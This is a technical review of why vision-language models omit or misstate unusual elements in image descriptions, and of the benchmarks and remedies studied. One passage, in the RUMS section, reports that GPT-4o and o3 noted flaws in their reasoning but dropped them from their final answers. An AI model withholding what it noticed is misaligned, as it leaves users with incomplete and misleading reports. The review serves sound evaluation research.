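# Techniques for making vision-language models mention unusual elements in image descriptions

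## Why descriptions leave out the unusual, and how it is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text. One common use is describing images, often for readers who have only the text to go by. The descriptions range from a sentence to several paragraphs. Blind people use them to learn what is in front of them, search systems use them to find pictures, and developers use them to train image generators.

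An unusual element is something visible in an image that people would not expect in such a scene, such as a third leg on a bird or a boat in a bathroom. VLMs often describe the ordinary scene that the picture resembles, and either leave the unusual element out or mention the ordinary thing in its place. Remedies range from rewording the prompt to retraining the model. Comparing them requires some understanding of why the failure happens and what each test measures, since the tests measure rather different things.

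### How a model writes a description

A typical VLM joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, the image features. A connecting network then maps these features into the numerical space that the language model uses for words, an arrangement that Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, describe for the open model LLaVA. From there on the language model handles picture and text as one sequence. For every word *w* it might write next (strictly, every fragment of a word) it computes a raw score, the logit *z*, and a standard formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

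$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The program picks either the most likely word or one drawn at random, weighted by probability. It then adds the word to the end of the text and repeats the computation.

*Breaking Common Sense* (Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) includes a picture of Albert Einstein holding a smartphone. In a simplified case with invented numbers, a model has written "Albert Einstein is holding a" and has only two candidates for the next word, "notebook" with a logit of 3 and "smartphone" with a logit of 2. Softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, so the model will usually write "notebook", even though the image features have made "smartphone" a serious candidate. The advantage of "notebook" comes from a prior, an expectation learned in training. Adding 2 to the logit of "smartphone" would swap the two probabilities.

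A description can go wrong in more than one way, and the scoring methods below treat the cases differently.

| Outcome | Example for the Einstein picture | False statement? | Smartphone reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mention | "Albert Einstein holds a smartphone." | No | Yes |
| Omission | "Albert Einstein, a man with white hair and a moustache." | No | No |
| Prior-driven error | "Albert Einstein holds a notebook." | Yes | No |
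| Hallucination | "Albert Einstein holds a smartphone next to a telescope." (There is no telescope.) | Yes | Yes |

Strictly, the notebook is also a hallucination, since the image does not support it. This error has its own name because the false statement gives what is usually true instead of the exception in the image. Naming the smartphone is enough for a correct mention, even if the description doesn't call it odd.

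Models make prior-driven errors in plain captions. BLIP2, a model from 2023, described ice skates on a parquet floor as being on an ice rink. *CapArena* (2025), a comparison of detailed captions, includes an "Unusual Scene" example in which GPT-4o followed the common assumption that a towed truck has its front end off the ground, when the rear was raised. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *MissingBench-Verified* on familiar objects that lacked an expected part, and found a recurring tendency to report the part as present.

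Omissions arise differently from prior-driven errors, which occur at a single word, as when the model writes "notebook" instead of "smartphone" after "Einstein is holding a". In an omission, the model never writes "is holding a", because at each earlier step some other continuation was more likely. A technique that corrects the choice between "notebook" and "smartphone" may therefore do nothing for a description that never mentions what Einstein is holding.

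### Why training favours the usual

Developers train these models to give high probability to the text that accompanies their training images. Rare scenes are scarce in that material, so the usual continuation gets most of the practice. Qu and Xie measured what scarcity does. For pairs of words in the captions of 400 million images they computed pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

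which is high when two things appear together more often than chance would have it, and which discounts how common each is by itself. They then generated images for 200,000 pairs and had CLIP, an image encoder that many VLMs contain, name the main object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the rarest 5% of pairings than on the commonest 5%. Pasting a small picture of an unlikely companion into an ordinary photograph also lowered accuracy, by up to 10 points. Larger encoders hardly helped: the gap went from 14.8 points in the smallest to 13.4 in the largest. The same correlation appeared when LLaVA, which is built on CLIP, answered questions about images. Qu and Xie did not test descriptions, but a model that misidentifies an object because of its company will hardly describe it correctly. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) reports a compatible result for VLMs that refer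 to objects in edited photographs: the surrounding scene helps identification when the object belongs there and hinders it when it does not.

A second explanation is that people who write captions leave out what they take for granted. Greater scale does not fix this reporting bias, according to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026). But the bias is a weaker explanation for missing oddities, because people tend to omit the obvious and mention the strange. In a 2015 experiment by Westerbeek and colleagues, cited in *Color Overmodification Emerges from Data-Driven Learning and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2022), speakers mentioned an object's colour about 20% of the time when the colour was typical and about 75% when it was not. Human captions of strange scenes should therefore be good training data, but there are probably too few of them.

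VLMs also differ from people in what they include in a description. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, erased objects one at a time from 307 everyday scenes and identified the critical object in each as the one whose removal changed the description most. Two groups of people agreed on that object in 73% of scenes, while 19 VLMs matched the human choice in only 57% to 65%. Object size and central position influenced the models' descriptions more than people's. The study used ordinary scenes and did not test unusual elements directly, but descriptions that favour large objects will tend to omit a small oddity, such as a phone in a hand.

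*Surprisal reveals diversity gaps in image captioning* (Ilinykh and Dobnik, 2025) comes close to testing whether models simply prefer bland wording, but its result depends on which body of text sets the standard of predictability, so it cannot show that models are blander than people. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that a scoring model gives it after the preceding words, so a predictable word has low surprisal. The study used 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with five human captions per image. Five VLMs each wrote one caption per photograph, and the study compared how much surprisal varied within each set of five captions. With a simple scorer trained only on captions, the variance was 5.20 for people and 2.17 for models that always chose the most likely word. Random sampling raised the models' variance to 4.08, against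 5.03 for people. With GPT-2, a general language model, as the scorer, the order reversed, with 1.57 for people and 2.02 for models.

The figures on length are more reliable. Human captions averaged about 10 words and the models' about 39, although the prompt told the models to skip unimportant details. Lack of room is therefore unlikely to explain why the models leave out unusual elements.

### Scoring a description

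Precision is the share of what a description states that is true of the image. Recall, or coverage, is the share of what is in the image, or of its annotated oddities, that the description reports. Suppose a description of the Einstein picture makes ten statements, of which eight are true. Suppose also that the picture contains two oddities, the smartphone and a pair of roller skates, and that the description reports only the phone. Precision is 8/10 = 0.8 and recall is 1/2 = 0.5. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

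$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall. When recall counts only oddities, F1 drops to zero if the description reports neither oddity, however accurate the rest is. But a description can miss every oddity and still get a good F1 score if the study measures recall over everything in the picture.

One widely used measure deals with precision alone. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which counts named objects that are absent from the image. It has two versions:

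$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a picture with no bench. It names three objects, one of them absent, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 0.33 and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1. On CIDEr, an older metric based on word overlap with human captions, this caption scored 0.87, while a correct one without the bench scored 0.54. They also found that models which hallucinated more tended to make the mistakes that a language model would predict from the preceding words alone, which was early evidence that priors contributed to hallucination.

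CHAIR is still a poor measure of whether captions mention oddities. It recognises 80 types of object and checks only their names, so a three-legged bird counts only as a bird. It also doesn't penalise omissions, so the caption that mentions Einstein's moustache but omits the phone gets a perfect score. Rohrbach and colleagues acknowledged that missing a salient object is also a failure, but argued that captions are summaries and need not list everything.

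Long descriptions need a finer measure, so Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, split a caption into single claims and check each one. For example, "A house has a red roof and a chimney" becomes one claim about the roof and another about the chimney. GPT-4o splits the caption and judges each claim against the image and a reference caption. The score is the share of claims judged true, which is precision as defined above. The same paper presents CapMAS, a system that corrects captions in a similar way. To validate the score, they planted errors in captions. Clean captions scored 62.8, captions with false objects 52.3 and captions with false relations 51.9. False attributes lowered the score only to 60.9, which is a concern here because many oddities are attributes, such as a black banana. Since even clean captions scored only about 63, the score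 is better for comparing captions than for estimating how much of one is true.

*CaptionQA* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage by having a language model answer about 50 multiple-choice questions per image from the caption alone. If the caption contains everything in the image, the model should be able to answer them. *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 74 questions per image and adds an "Uncertain" option, which comes close to separating omission from error. When asked what Einstein is holding, a model given the moustache caption should choose "Uncertain", and a model given the notebook caption will choose "notebook". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is imperfect because it depends on the model answering the questions. The model has its own priors and may guess "notebook" when the caption mentions no object.

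With this many questions, a single oddity also has little effect on the score. If one question in 74 concerns the smartphone, leaving it out lowers a caption's score by less than 1.5 percentage points. Huang and colleagues also removed candidate images whose composition did not look natural, which, if anything, removes strange scenes. A test of unusual elements needs images with known oddities and a separate score for them.

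### Asking about an oddity and counting its mention

The best-known collection of such images is WHOOPS!, published by Bitton-Guetta and colleagues in 2023, with 500 synthetic images and 10,874 annotations. Thirty designers each began with two things that go together, such as Einstein and a notebook, and replaced one of them. They then refined the output of an image generator over about 25 rounds per picture. For 100 of the images, the designers also made a normal version. When three people sorted each of these pictures as weird or normal, their majority vote was right 92% of the time, and all three agreed in 70% of cases. The best model was right 73% of the time after fine-tuning on part of the collection.

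The human figure is a baseline for recognising an oddity on request. It does not measure how many people would mention the smartphone if they were only asked to describe the picture. Most tests of models have the same limit. *CAVE* (2025), for instance, uses real photographs and asks models to describe the anomaly, so the request itself reveals that there is one. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) treats "what is unusual in this image?" as a flawed question for this reason.

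Ma and colleagues' benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 questions about rare but real scenes, with no hint in the wording. Each model answers first without the image, which reveals its prior, and then with it. The score is the share of items on which the model repeats its first answer although the image contradicts it. This is a form of bias rate, the share of answers on unusual images that match the usual, wrong answer. GPT-5.5 scored 26%, Gemini 3 Flash 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%. Ma and colleagues conclude that scale does not solve the problem, though their overall rates fall as models get larger, from 52% to 30% within the InternVL3.5 family. These rates measure errors caused by the prior, but they don't measure omission, because the multiple-choice format points the model to the relevant part of the picture and requires an answer. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) uses sentence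 completion, which has much the same drawback because the model must supply some word.

There are good reasons to doubt that a model's score on visual questions can stand in for a count of the unusual elements it mentions. In *CaptionQA*, models that did almost equally well on questions about images lost up to 32% when a reader had to answer from their captions alone. Lee and colleagues likewise found that results on visual questions may not track the ability to write detailed captions. The instruction also matters a great deal. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) pasted a star or a faint disc onto 12 medical images. GPT-4o never reported the star when told to count ribs, but reported it nearly every time when told to describe everything, "including anything unexpected or artificial". An ordinary request for a description presumably falls somewhere between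 these two instructions.

Two studies come closer to measuring how often captions leave out the unusual. In the first, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues had BLIP2 caption 300 images, divided among weird pictures, their normal counterparts and similar natural photographs, and asked people whether each caption was correct. The raters accepted 89% of the captions for normal and for natural images but only 49% for weird ones. In 40% of the matched triplets, only the weird picture's caption failed, so the synthetic look of the images was not the main problem. This is good evidence that unusual elements make plain captions less accurate, at least for a 2023 model. But the "incorrect" rating does not distinguish a caption that wrongly says "ice rink" from one that leaves out something important.

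Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, tested eight later models on ContraSense, a set of generated counter-intuitive images. All eight models' captions overlapped less with the reference text for these images than for normal ones. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 22.97 to 19.05 on METEOR, a word-matching score. Different wording alone can cause a drop that large, and Lin and colleagues did not count how many captions named the oddity. They also found a wide gap between people (96.04%) and GPT-4.1 (60.03%), but on multiple-choice questions rather than captions.

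No study published by December 2026 appears to have given a current model images with annotated oddities, asked only for a description, and counted how many descriptions mention each oddity, miss it or replace it with the usual thing. Most of the materials for such a study exist. The human captions in WHOOPS! name both of the things that clash, and an "Uncertain" option can distinguish descriptions that don't address the oddity from those that get it wrong. The study would also need matched ordinary pictures, because a model that called everything strange would have perfect recall, and only those pictures would show how often it reports ordinary or absent things as unusual.

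## Tests of whether a model sees more than it says

A model can leave the smartphone out of its description of the Einstein picture either because it could not make out the phone or because it could but wrote about something else. A new prompt may fix the second problem, but it cannot make the model describe something it has not perceived.

To tell whether a model failed to see an element or only failed to mention it, researchers usually test the same model on the same image with more than one prompt. The model counts as having seen the element if any prompt brings out the right answer, so a miss under another prompt is not treated as a failure of perception. A model can also answer correctly by habit, particularly when "yes" and "no" are the only choices, which weakens several of the results below. The five studies in this section scored replies to instructions, answers to closed questions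 and predictions of single missing words. None counted how often a plain description mentions an unusual element.

### Flaws that models raise only when asked

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test called RUMS (Reasoning in Underspecified and Misspecified Scenarios). Each item pairs an image with an instruction that sounds reasonable but has a hidden flaw. The instruction may refer to a missing object, such as a frying pan when the stove is empty. It may be ambiguous, like "Turn off the computer and store it away" when the desk holds several computers. It may ask about something with contradictory labels, such as the brand of a lipstick that a web page calls MAC in one place and Petansy in another. Or it may be impossible, like moving a sofa through a doorway that is plainly too narrow.

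Only some of these flaws count as unusual elements. The web page with two brands does and the sofa arguably does, but two computers on a desk are not unusual, and a missing pan is not visible. RUMS has 654 items according to its four category totals, though the paper's introduction gives 643. A language model drafted the instructions, and human reviewers kept only those whose flaw was unstated but clear.

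Six models first replied to each instruction without any hint, and another model judged whether the reply mentioned the flaw. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 mentioned 31.49% of the flaws and GPT-4o 35.37%. The four open models mentioned between 7% and 22%. Yan and colleagues then asked yes/no questions that named the kind of flaw, such as whether the object in the instruction was present. o3 answered 83.48% of these correctly and GPT-4o 65.08%.

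| Flaw | Items | Right answer when asked | o3, unprompted | o3, asked | GPT-4o, unprompted | GPT-4o, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 142 | No | 28.16% | 96.47% | 44.36% | 90.14% |
| Ambiguous reference | 82 | Yes | 37.80% | 97.56% | 37.03% | 95.12% |
| Contradiction | 272 | Yes | 25.36% | 75.36% | 32.35% | 28.67% |
| Impossible task | 158 | No | 41.77% | 78.48% | 31.64% | 89.80% |
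| All | 654 | | 31.49% | 83.48% | 35.37% | 65.08% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary skills but fail to use them unprompted. The direct questions are limited evidence for this because every question in a category has the same right answer. A program that always answered "yes" would score 54% overall, only 11 points below GPT-4o. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96% on missing objects, where the answer is always "no", and 3% on contradictions, where it is always "yes". A bias toward "no" would explain both scores. A general bias toward one answer cannot explain o3's result, since it scored at least 75% whichever answer was right. However, o3 could have a different bias for each question, which could be ruled out only by testing it on matched items without a flaw.

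GPT-4o's result on contradictions matters more here than its total because these items are the closest to an oddity in a picture. GPT-4o did slightly worse when asked directly whether the page contained an inconsistency than when unprompted, so this comparison shows no sign that it saw more contradictions than it mentioned. On the same comparison, o3 rose from 25% to 75%.

Yan and colleagues also looked for flaws that models mentioned in their reasoning but left out of their answers. They asked each model to write its reasoning and its answer in separate marked passages, and had the judge score each passage separately. GPT-4o's reasoning mentioned 40.89% of the flaws and its final answers only 17.74%, a gap of 23.15 points. The gap was 14.53 points for o3 and close to zero for the open models. Yan and colleagues suggest that training for compliance leads the stronger models to leave out flaws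 they have noticed.

In its plain replies, GPT-4o had already raised 35.37% of the flaws. Its separate reasoning raised only about 5 points more, while the share in its final answer fell by half. o3's reasoning raised fewer flaws (27.98%) than its plain replies had. The format itself probably accounts for much of the gap between the reasoning and the final answer. A model that has just noted two brand names may think the answer should include only one of them, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their format may have been too constraining.

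Two further interventions changed the prompt. In the first, a message before the conversation described a cautious assistant that questions requests and puts correctness above compliance. This persona raised o3's score by 14.83 points and GPT-4o's by 15.23. GPT-4o gained 36.70 points on impossible tasks but lost 6.54 on ambiguous references. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained almost nothing overall and lost 13.41 points on ambiguous references.

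The second intervention let the models ask the user a clarifying question, which the judge counted as a success if it referred to the flaw. When asking was optional, o3 asked in only 13.76% of cases and its score hardly changed, while GPT-4o asked in about half and its score rose to 58.19%. When asking was required, o3 scored 94.62% and GPT-4o 96.32%.

These last figures are hard to reconcile with the results of the direct questions. Even if all of GPT-4o's failures when required to ask a question were contradictions, it must have raised about 91% of the contradictions, most of which it had missed when asked about them directly. Having to ask a question may make a model compare the details on a page. Or the judge may have been generous and accepted a vague question about the brand as a sign that the model had noticed two brands.

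The compulsory questions also cannot reveal false alarms, because every item in RUMS has a flaw. A model that must ask a question will ask one about a flawless page too. Frequent asking can go unpenalized even when questions are optional. The open model InternVL2.5-8B chose to ask in 91% of cases, and its score rose from 7.49% to 80.25%. RUMS does not penalize asking this often, but it would be a nuisance in other settings. For image descriptions, the equivalent of a compulsory question is an instruction to name something odd, and its value depends on what the model writes about an ordinary scene, such as a kitchen with nothing unusual in it.

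### Worked examples as a test of perception

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies in-context learning, which means placing solved examples in the prompt without retraining the model. Suppose a model says that a three-legged peacock has two legs. The researcher shows it other animals labelled with the correct number of legs, such as a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, and repeats the question. Ordinary pictures, like the parrot, are half of the design. If the answer changes to three, the model could already count the legs, but its prior from training overrode the count. If the answer stays at two, the model may not be able to count them.

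The test asks five closed questions: how many legs an animal has, what colour it is, what shape a traffic sign has, which way an object faces, and where one object is relative to another. It uses 650 ordinary images and 510 counterfactual images, which contradict a common expectation. Google's Gemini produced both kinds, so a synthetic look does not distinguish the counterfactual ones. Two people labelled each image without knowing the intended answer, and rejected 426 of the 936 counterfactual candidates. The prompts included up to 32 examples, which mixed ordinary and counterfactual images and were spread evenly over the possible answers. Wang and colleagues repeated each question with ten different sets of examples.

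If the examples merely taught the model how to format its answer, accuracy should rise equally on both kinds of image. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL received 16 examples instead of none. The versions have 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Question | 32B, counterfactual | 32B, ordinary | 235B, counterfactual | 235B, ordinary |
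|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Sign shape | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Relative position | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |
| All five | +15.1 | −1.6 | +27.2 | +2.9 |

The gains are almost entirely on the counterfactual images, which is good evidence that many of the original errors were not failures of vision. The figure for direction is harder to interpret because all its counterfactual images show something facing up or down and none of its ordinary ones do. A general reluctance to answer "up" or "down" would therefore give the same result as an expectation about the particular object.

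Several controls support the main interpretation. The 32B model's accuracy at counting legs was 32.1% with no examples and 54.4% with examples of counting legs. It was 28.4% when blank images replaced the example pictures, 34.6% with examples about animals' colours, and 43.5% with examples of counting simple shapes, so both the content of the examples and their closeness to the question mattered. In another experiment, without any examples, Wang and colleagues blocked the parts of the image representation that decode to something like "peacock". Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 46.3%, as one would expect if the model had been basing its answers on the species it recognised. Blocking the same number of random parts lowered accuracy to 28.2%.

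However, the method fixed only some of the errors. After seeing 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 32B went from 4.2% to 35.8% correct on the counterfactual animals, so it still miscounted nearly two in three. Google's Gemma-4 31B improved more, from 21.3% to 70.1%. The method also lowered accuracy on ordinary animals by 6 to 7 points. This may be because about half of the examples showed an exception, which makes exceptions seem more common than they are in most people's photographs, though Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' unreliable counting.

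The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL made smaller and less selective gains than larger models, and the 8B version lost 11.5 points on counterfactual directions. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the answers attached to 32 examples of plain shapes, the 235B model fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, but a 2B model hardly changed. This suggests that smaller models gain less because they make little use of the examples.

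Examples also failed to teach models a skill they lacked. Wang and colleagues asked models to count 8 to 16 plain shapes in an image, a task where prior expectations about animals can't interfere. Examples helped for some numbers and hurt for others, such as 10 and 15.

It is unclear how far these results apply to descriptions. Each set of examples illustrated one known question, and examples about colour did little to improve counting. Someone who wants a description does not know in advance whether the oddity will be a leg, a colour or a telephone. Examples of whole descriptions that mention oddities might work better, but Wang and colleagues did not try them. The prompts are also long, since 16 or 32 example images can take more than 100,000 tokens, the units in which a model processes its input.

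### Differences that models fail to see

*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) found weak skills of this sort in many models from 2024. In each picture in its benchmark, SalBench, one object differs from a group of similar ones, like a large circle among small circles, and the model has to name every feature that sets it apart. The choices are orientation, colour, focus, shape, size, location and pattern for the 2,001 photographs, and orientation, colour and size for the 2,514 computer-made grids. The prompt states that one object is different, so a model that sees the difference should report it.

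GPT-4o scored 47.6 on the photographs and 89.2 on the grids. The first figure is an F1 score averaged over the seven features, although the abstract calls it an accuracy. GPT-4o scored around 90 for colour, between 30 and 36 for size, and between 5 and 28 for location, depending on how many other objects were in the picture. More than 80% of the photographs involve a difference in colour, but colour counts for only a seventh of the average, so the 47.6 probably understates how well GPT-4o spotted odd objects.

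Helping the model find the odd object did not raise its score. GPT-4o scored 47.3 on the photographs when the prompt gave the object's coordinates, and 42.6 when a red box was drawn around the object. Worked examples did not help either, with scores of 38.9 after three and 41.9 after five. If GPT-4o's only problem had been finding the object, the red box should have raised its score. The remaining explanations are that it could not see how the object differed, or that it saw the difference but chose the wrong category for it. The second is quite possible for photographs, where it is not always obvious whether an object stands out by its shape or its pattern. Dahou and colleagues concede that differences in focus are hard for people too.

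The grids separate these explanations better, because each odd object differs in a single feature and the size of the difference varies. GPT-4o identified an odd size in 93.3% of cases when the difference was large, 59.1% when it was moderate and 36.8% when it was slight. For colour, its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 66.1%. The question and the possible answers stayed the same, so neither confusion over the headings nor a tendency to leave oddities out can explain the decline. The model failed to perceive the differences, though they were much harder to see than a smartphone in someone's hand. This failure matters most for oddities of degree, such as a cup slightly too big for its saucer.

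Dahou and colleagues tried to fix this weakness by training models on a million generated pictures alongside ordinary training data. The four resulting models scored only 16 to 19 on detecting the odd feature in a grid. Always answering "orientation" would score 17, so the training seems to have failed outright and is poor evidence on whether models can learn to see such differences.

### Sorting errors by their cause

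In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) looked inside models for answers they didn't give. A language model computes each word in a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is used to score possible next words. The logit lens applies that scoring step to a middle layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would have written had it stopped there. Zhang applied it to the wrong answers that three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. In 68.5% to 91.0% of the errors, depending on the model, at least one middle layer ranked the right answer first.

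This result may not mean that the models had usually detected the right answer internally. Zhang also reports that the right answer appeared in the middle layers in 95% to 100% of the cases where a model wrongly said "no", but in under 5% of those where it wrongly said "yes". Middle layers that leaned towards "yes" whatever the picture showed would produce the same pattern. In a second experiment, Zhang took the internal state from a question that the model had answered correctly and inserted it into the middle layers while the model processed one that it had got wrong. Replacing whole layers in this way corrected the answer in at most one of 50 attempts, though a single attention head in one model was an exception. The information that the logit lens finds in those layers therefore does not appear to control what the model writes.

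Zhang sorts the errors into three types, starting from each model's default answer ("yes" for LLaVA-1.5 and "no" for the other two). A wrong answer that matches the default counts as prior override. Any other wrong answer counts as "encoded but disconnected" if a middle layer held the right answer, and as a perception failure if none did.

| Type of error | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
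|---|---|---|---|
| Perception failure | 0% | 12% | 50% |
| Encoded but disconnected | 74% | 9% | 8% |
| Prior override | 26% | 79% | 42% |

The shares differ so much between models that a remedy tuned on one may well fail on another. They are less useful for deciding whether a model saw the object, because an error in the default direction counts as prior override even if no layer held the right answer. The 79% for Qwen2.5-VL therefore includes any objects that the model missed and then denied by default.

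Zhang tried two treatments, one for prior override and one for "encoded but disconnected" errors, and offers none for perception failures. Adding "when in doubt, say yes" to the prompt corrected about 20% of the prior-override errors in the two models that default to "no". In LLaVA-1.5, adding the scores from a middle layer to the final logits corrected 85.9% of the "encoded but disconnected" errors and none of the prior-override ones. Sorting errors into these types requires the true answers, which are unavailable for a new picture, and Zhang claims no net gain in accuracy. Telling a model to say "yes" when in doubt will naturally correct some wrong denials but also produce some wrong affirmations.

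In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) break the problem down by asking about the steps that lead to an answer. The model's task is to fill in a missing word in a caption, which is at least a small part of describing an image. In one example, women on a beach are playing soccer while men play volleyball, and the caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach." A model that relies on the words will write "volleyball". To locate the failure, Fang and colleagues ask whether anyone is playing soccer, then whether the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball, and then whether the reverse is true.

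They took cases the model got wrong when it had only the text, and compared those where the image corrected the answer with those where the error remained. When the error remained, scores averaged 10 to 11 points lower on the first two steps and 34 points lower on the third. Gemma 3 4B passed the first step in 92.9% of its remaining errors but the third in only 16.1%. For example, it would agree that the women were playing soccer, and then also agree that they were playing volleyball.

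The right answers are again "yes" in the first two steps and "no" in the third. A model that always answered "yes" would pass the first two without seeing anything, so the high scores there do not prove that a model recognised the soccer game. The third step is the better test, and the models often failed it.

The more telling result concerns the cases where a model passed every step. Fang and colleagues measured the pull of the text with the model's own probabilities when it has no image:

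$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\text{model's guess})}{P(\text{model's guess}) + P(\text{correct word})}$$

A $p_{\text{ling}}$ near 1 means that the text alone strongly favours the wrong word. Models that had passed every step filled in the right word in 93% to 98% of cases when $p_{\text{ling}}$ was below 0.99, and in 90% to 96% when it was 0.99 or above. A strong prior can therefore still cause a wrong answer when a model has everything else right, but it seldom does. In this task, at least, most wrong words come with some sign that the model had not fully understood the picture.

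Fang and colleagues then showed that wording alone can change a model's answer. In one pair of captions, a woman holds a mushroom "up to" a girl in one caption and "in front of" her in the other. Such a change can alter the word the model fills in, even though the picture is the same, the meaning is nearly the same, and the model answers the preliminary questions in the same way. Fang and colleagues selected 500 such pairs, 100 for each of five models. Because they chose the pairs to demonstrate the effect, the pairs show that it exists but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

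The effect may matter more for descriptions than for this task, because a model describing a picture writes the preceding words itself. If it opens with "Albert Einstein sits at his desk, holding", a pen or a notebook is already a likely continuation. A different opening could make the model more likely to mention the phone. These studies didn't test this, but it would help explain why the same model mentions an oddity in one description and not in the next.

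### Which failures each technique could repair

These studies point to three failures that need different treatments. The model may not perceive the unusual element, it may perceive it but use the word its prior favors, or it may be able to report it correctly but never mention it. The table lists the expected repairs from each family of techniques. Only the first two entries for worked examples are based on direct measurements in the studies above, and the others are inferences.

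| Technique | Not perceived | Overruled by the prior | Never brought up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that ask for anything unusual | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Worked examples | No | Often, in large models | Perhaps, if the examples are descriptions |
| Contrastive decoding | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Steering attention towards the image | Rarely | Yes | Perhaps |
| Training on strange images | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, if the captions name the oddity |
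| Region-level captions | Perhaps, with an enlarged crop | Perhaps | Yes |
| Checking pipelines | Yes, if the checker sees better | Yes | Yes, if the check covers omissions |

Prompts can help most with the third failure. The best evidence that such failures are common is the gap between what o3 mentioned unprompted and what it could confirm. *CAVE* reports a related gap between explaining an anomaly and detecting it. Contrastive decoding chooses words by comparing the model's scores for the real input with its scores for a damaged one. Steering changes the model's internal activity as it writes. Both act mainly on the choice of a single word, so neither is likely to prevent many omissions.

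If the model cannot perceive an element, the developer can have it caption an enlarged crop, which gives it more detail to work with. This might succeed where the red boxes in SalBench failed to help GPT-4o, since those boxes marked the right object without enlarging it. If the crop doesn't help either, the developer has to retrain the model or add a second one.

Before choosing a remedy, a developer can ask the model directly about the unusual element to find out whether it failed to detect the element or only failed to mention it. The developer should ask the same question about matched pictures with and without the element, so that neither "yes" nor "no" is always right. If the model cannot tell the two sets apart, rewording the request for a description is unlikely to help.

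## Prompts that ask for anything unusual

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy to apply, and its effect is easy to test because the model and the image stay the same. Researchers have asked models to report whatever is unusual in the picture, or warned them that the picture may be atypical. They have also instructed models to ignore prior knowledge, to double-check their answers, or to reason step by step before answering.

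The open request addresses omissions most directly, because it makes unusual things the subject of the answer. Researchers have tested the other instructions mostly on questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?", which already direct the model to the unusual element, so those tests measure prior-driven errors rather than omissions. None of the four studies in this section counted how often an ordinary description mentions something unusual. One scored lists of oddities that models wrote on request, and the other three scored mainly short answers.

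### Asking for oddities in real photographs

The most complete test of an open request is *CAVE*, which uses 361 photographs and screenshots from Reddit forums about confusing, irritating or unsafe things. Of these, 309 contain at least one anomaly and 52 are normal. Five crowd workers looked at each image, and trained annotators then merged their comments into a list of 334 anomalies. Examples include a lift with no button for the second floor and a man standing at the far end of a plank without safety gear.

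Even the plain prompt asks for anomalies, so the test measures how well an open request works but not how much the request adds to an ordinary description.

GPT-4o judged the answers by comparing every anomaly a model reported with every anomaly on the list. A reported anomaly with no match on the list counted as a false alarm, and a listed anomaly with no matching report counted as a miss. GPT-4o's judgements matched people's on 90% of 50 sample pairs. GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, but a check with a second judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found no sign that GPT-4o had favoured its own answers.

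GPT-4o did best of the eight models with the plain prompt, with an F1 score of 51.2. Even though the prompt asked for anomalies, GPT-4o missed half of them (50% recall), and almost half of what it reported was not on the list of anomalies (52.4% precision). The other seven models had F1 scores between 24.9 (Llama 3.2 90B) and 46.0 (OpenAI's o1).

The same prompt worked far better on artificial pictures. GPT-4o's F1 score was 85.3 on the generated images of WHOOPS!, and its recall was 91% on 500 photographs into which an editing program had inserted objects. Some inserted objects, such as half an elephant, had visible flaws that made them easier to spot. Generated scenes also tend to have one striking oddity and little clutter. A prompt that does well on such pictures may do much worse on a user's own photographs.

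Some kinds of oddity were much harder to find than others. With the plain prompt, the average F1 score across models was 53 for odd text and 51 for things that should not be there, but only 29 for breaks in a pattern and 25 for missing things. GPT-4o also tended to miss anomalies that people rated as less surprising or harder to notice.

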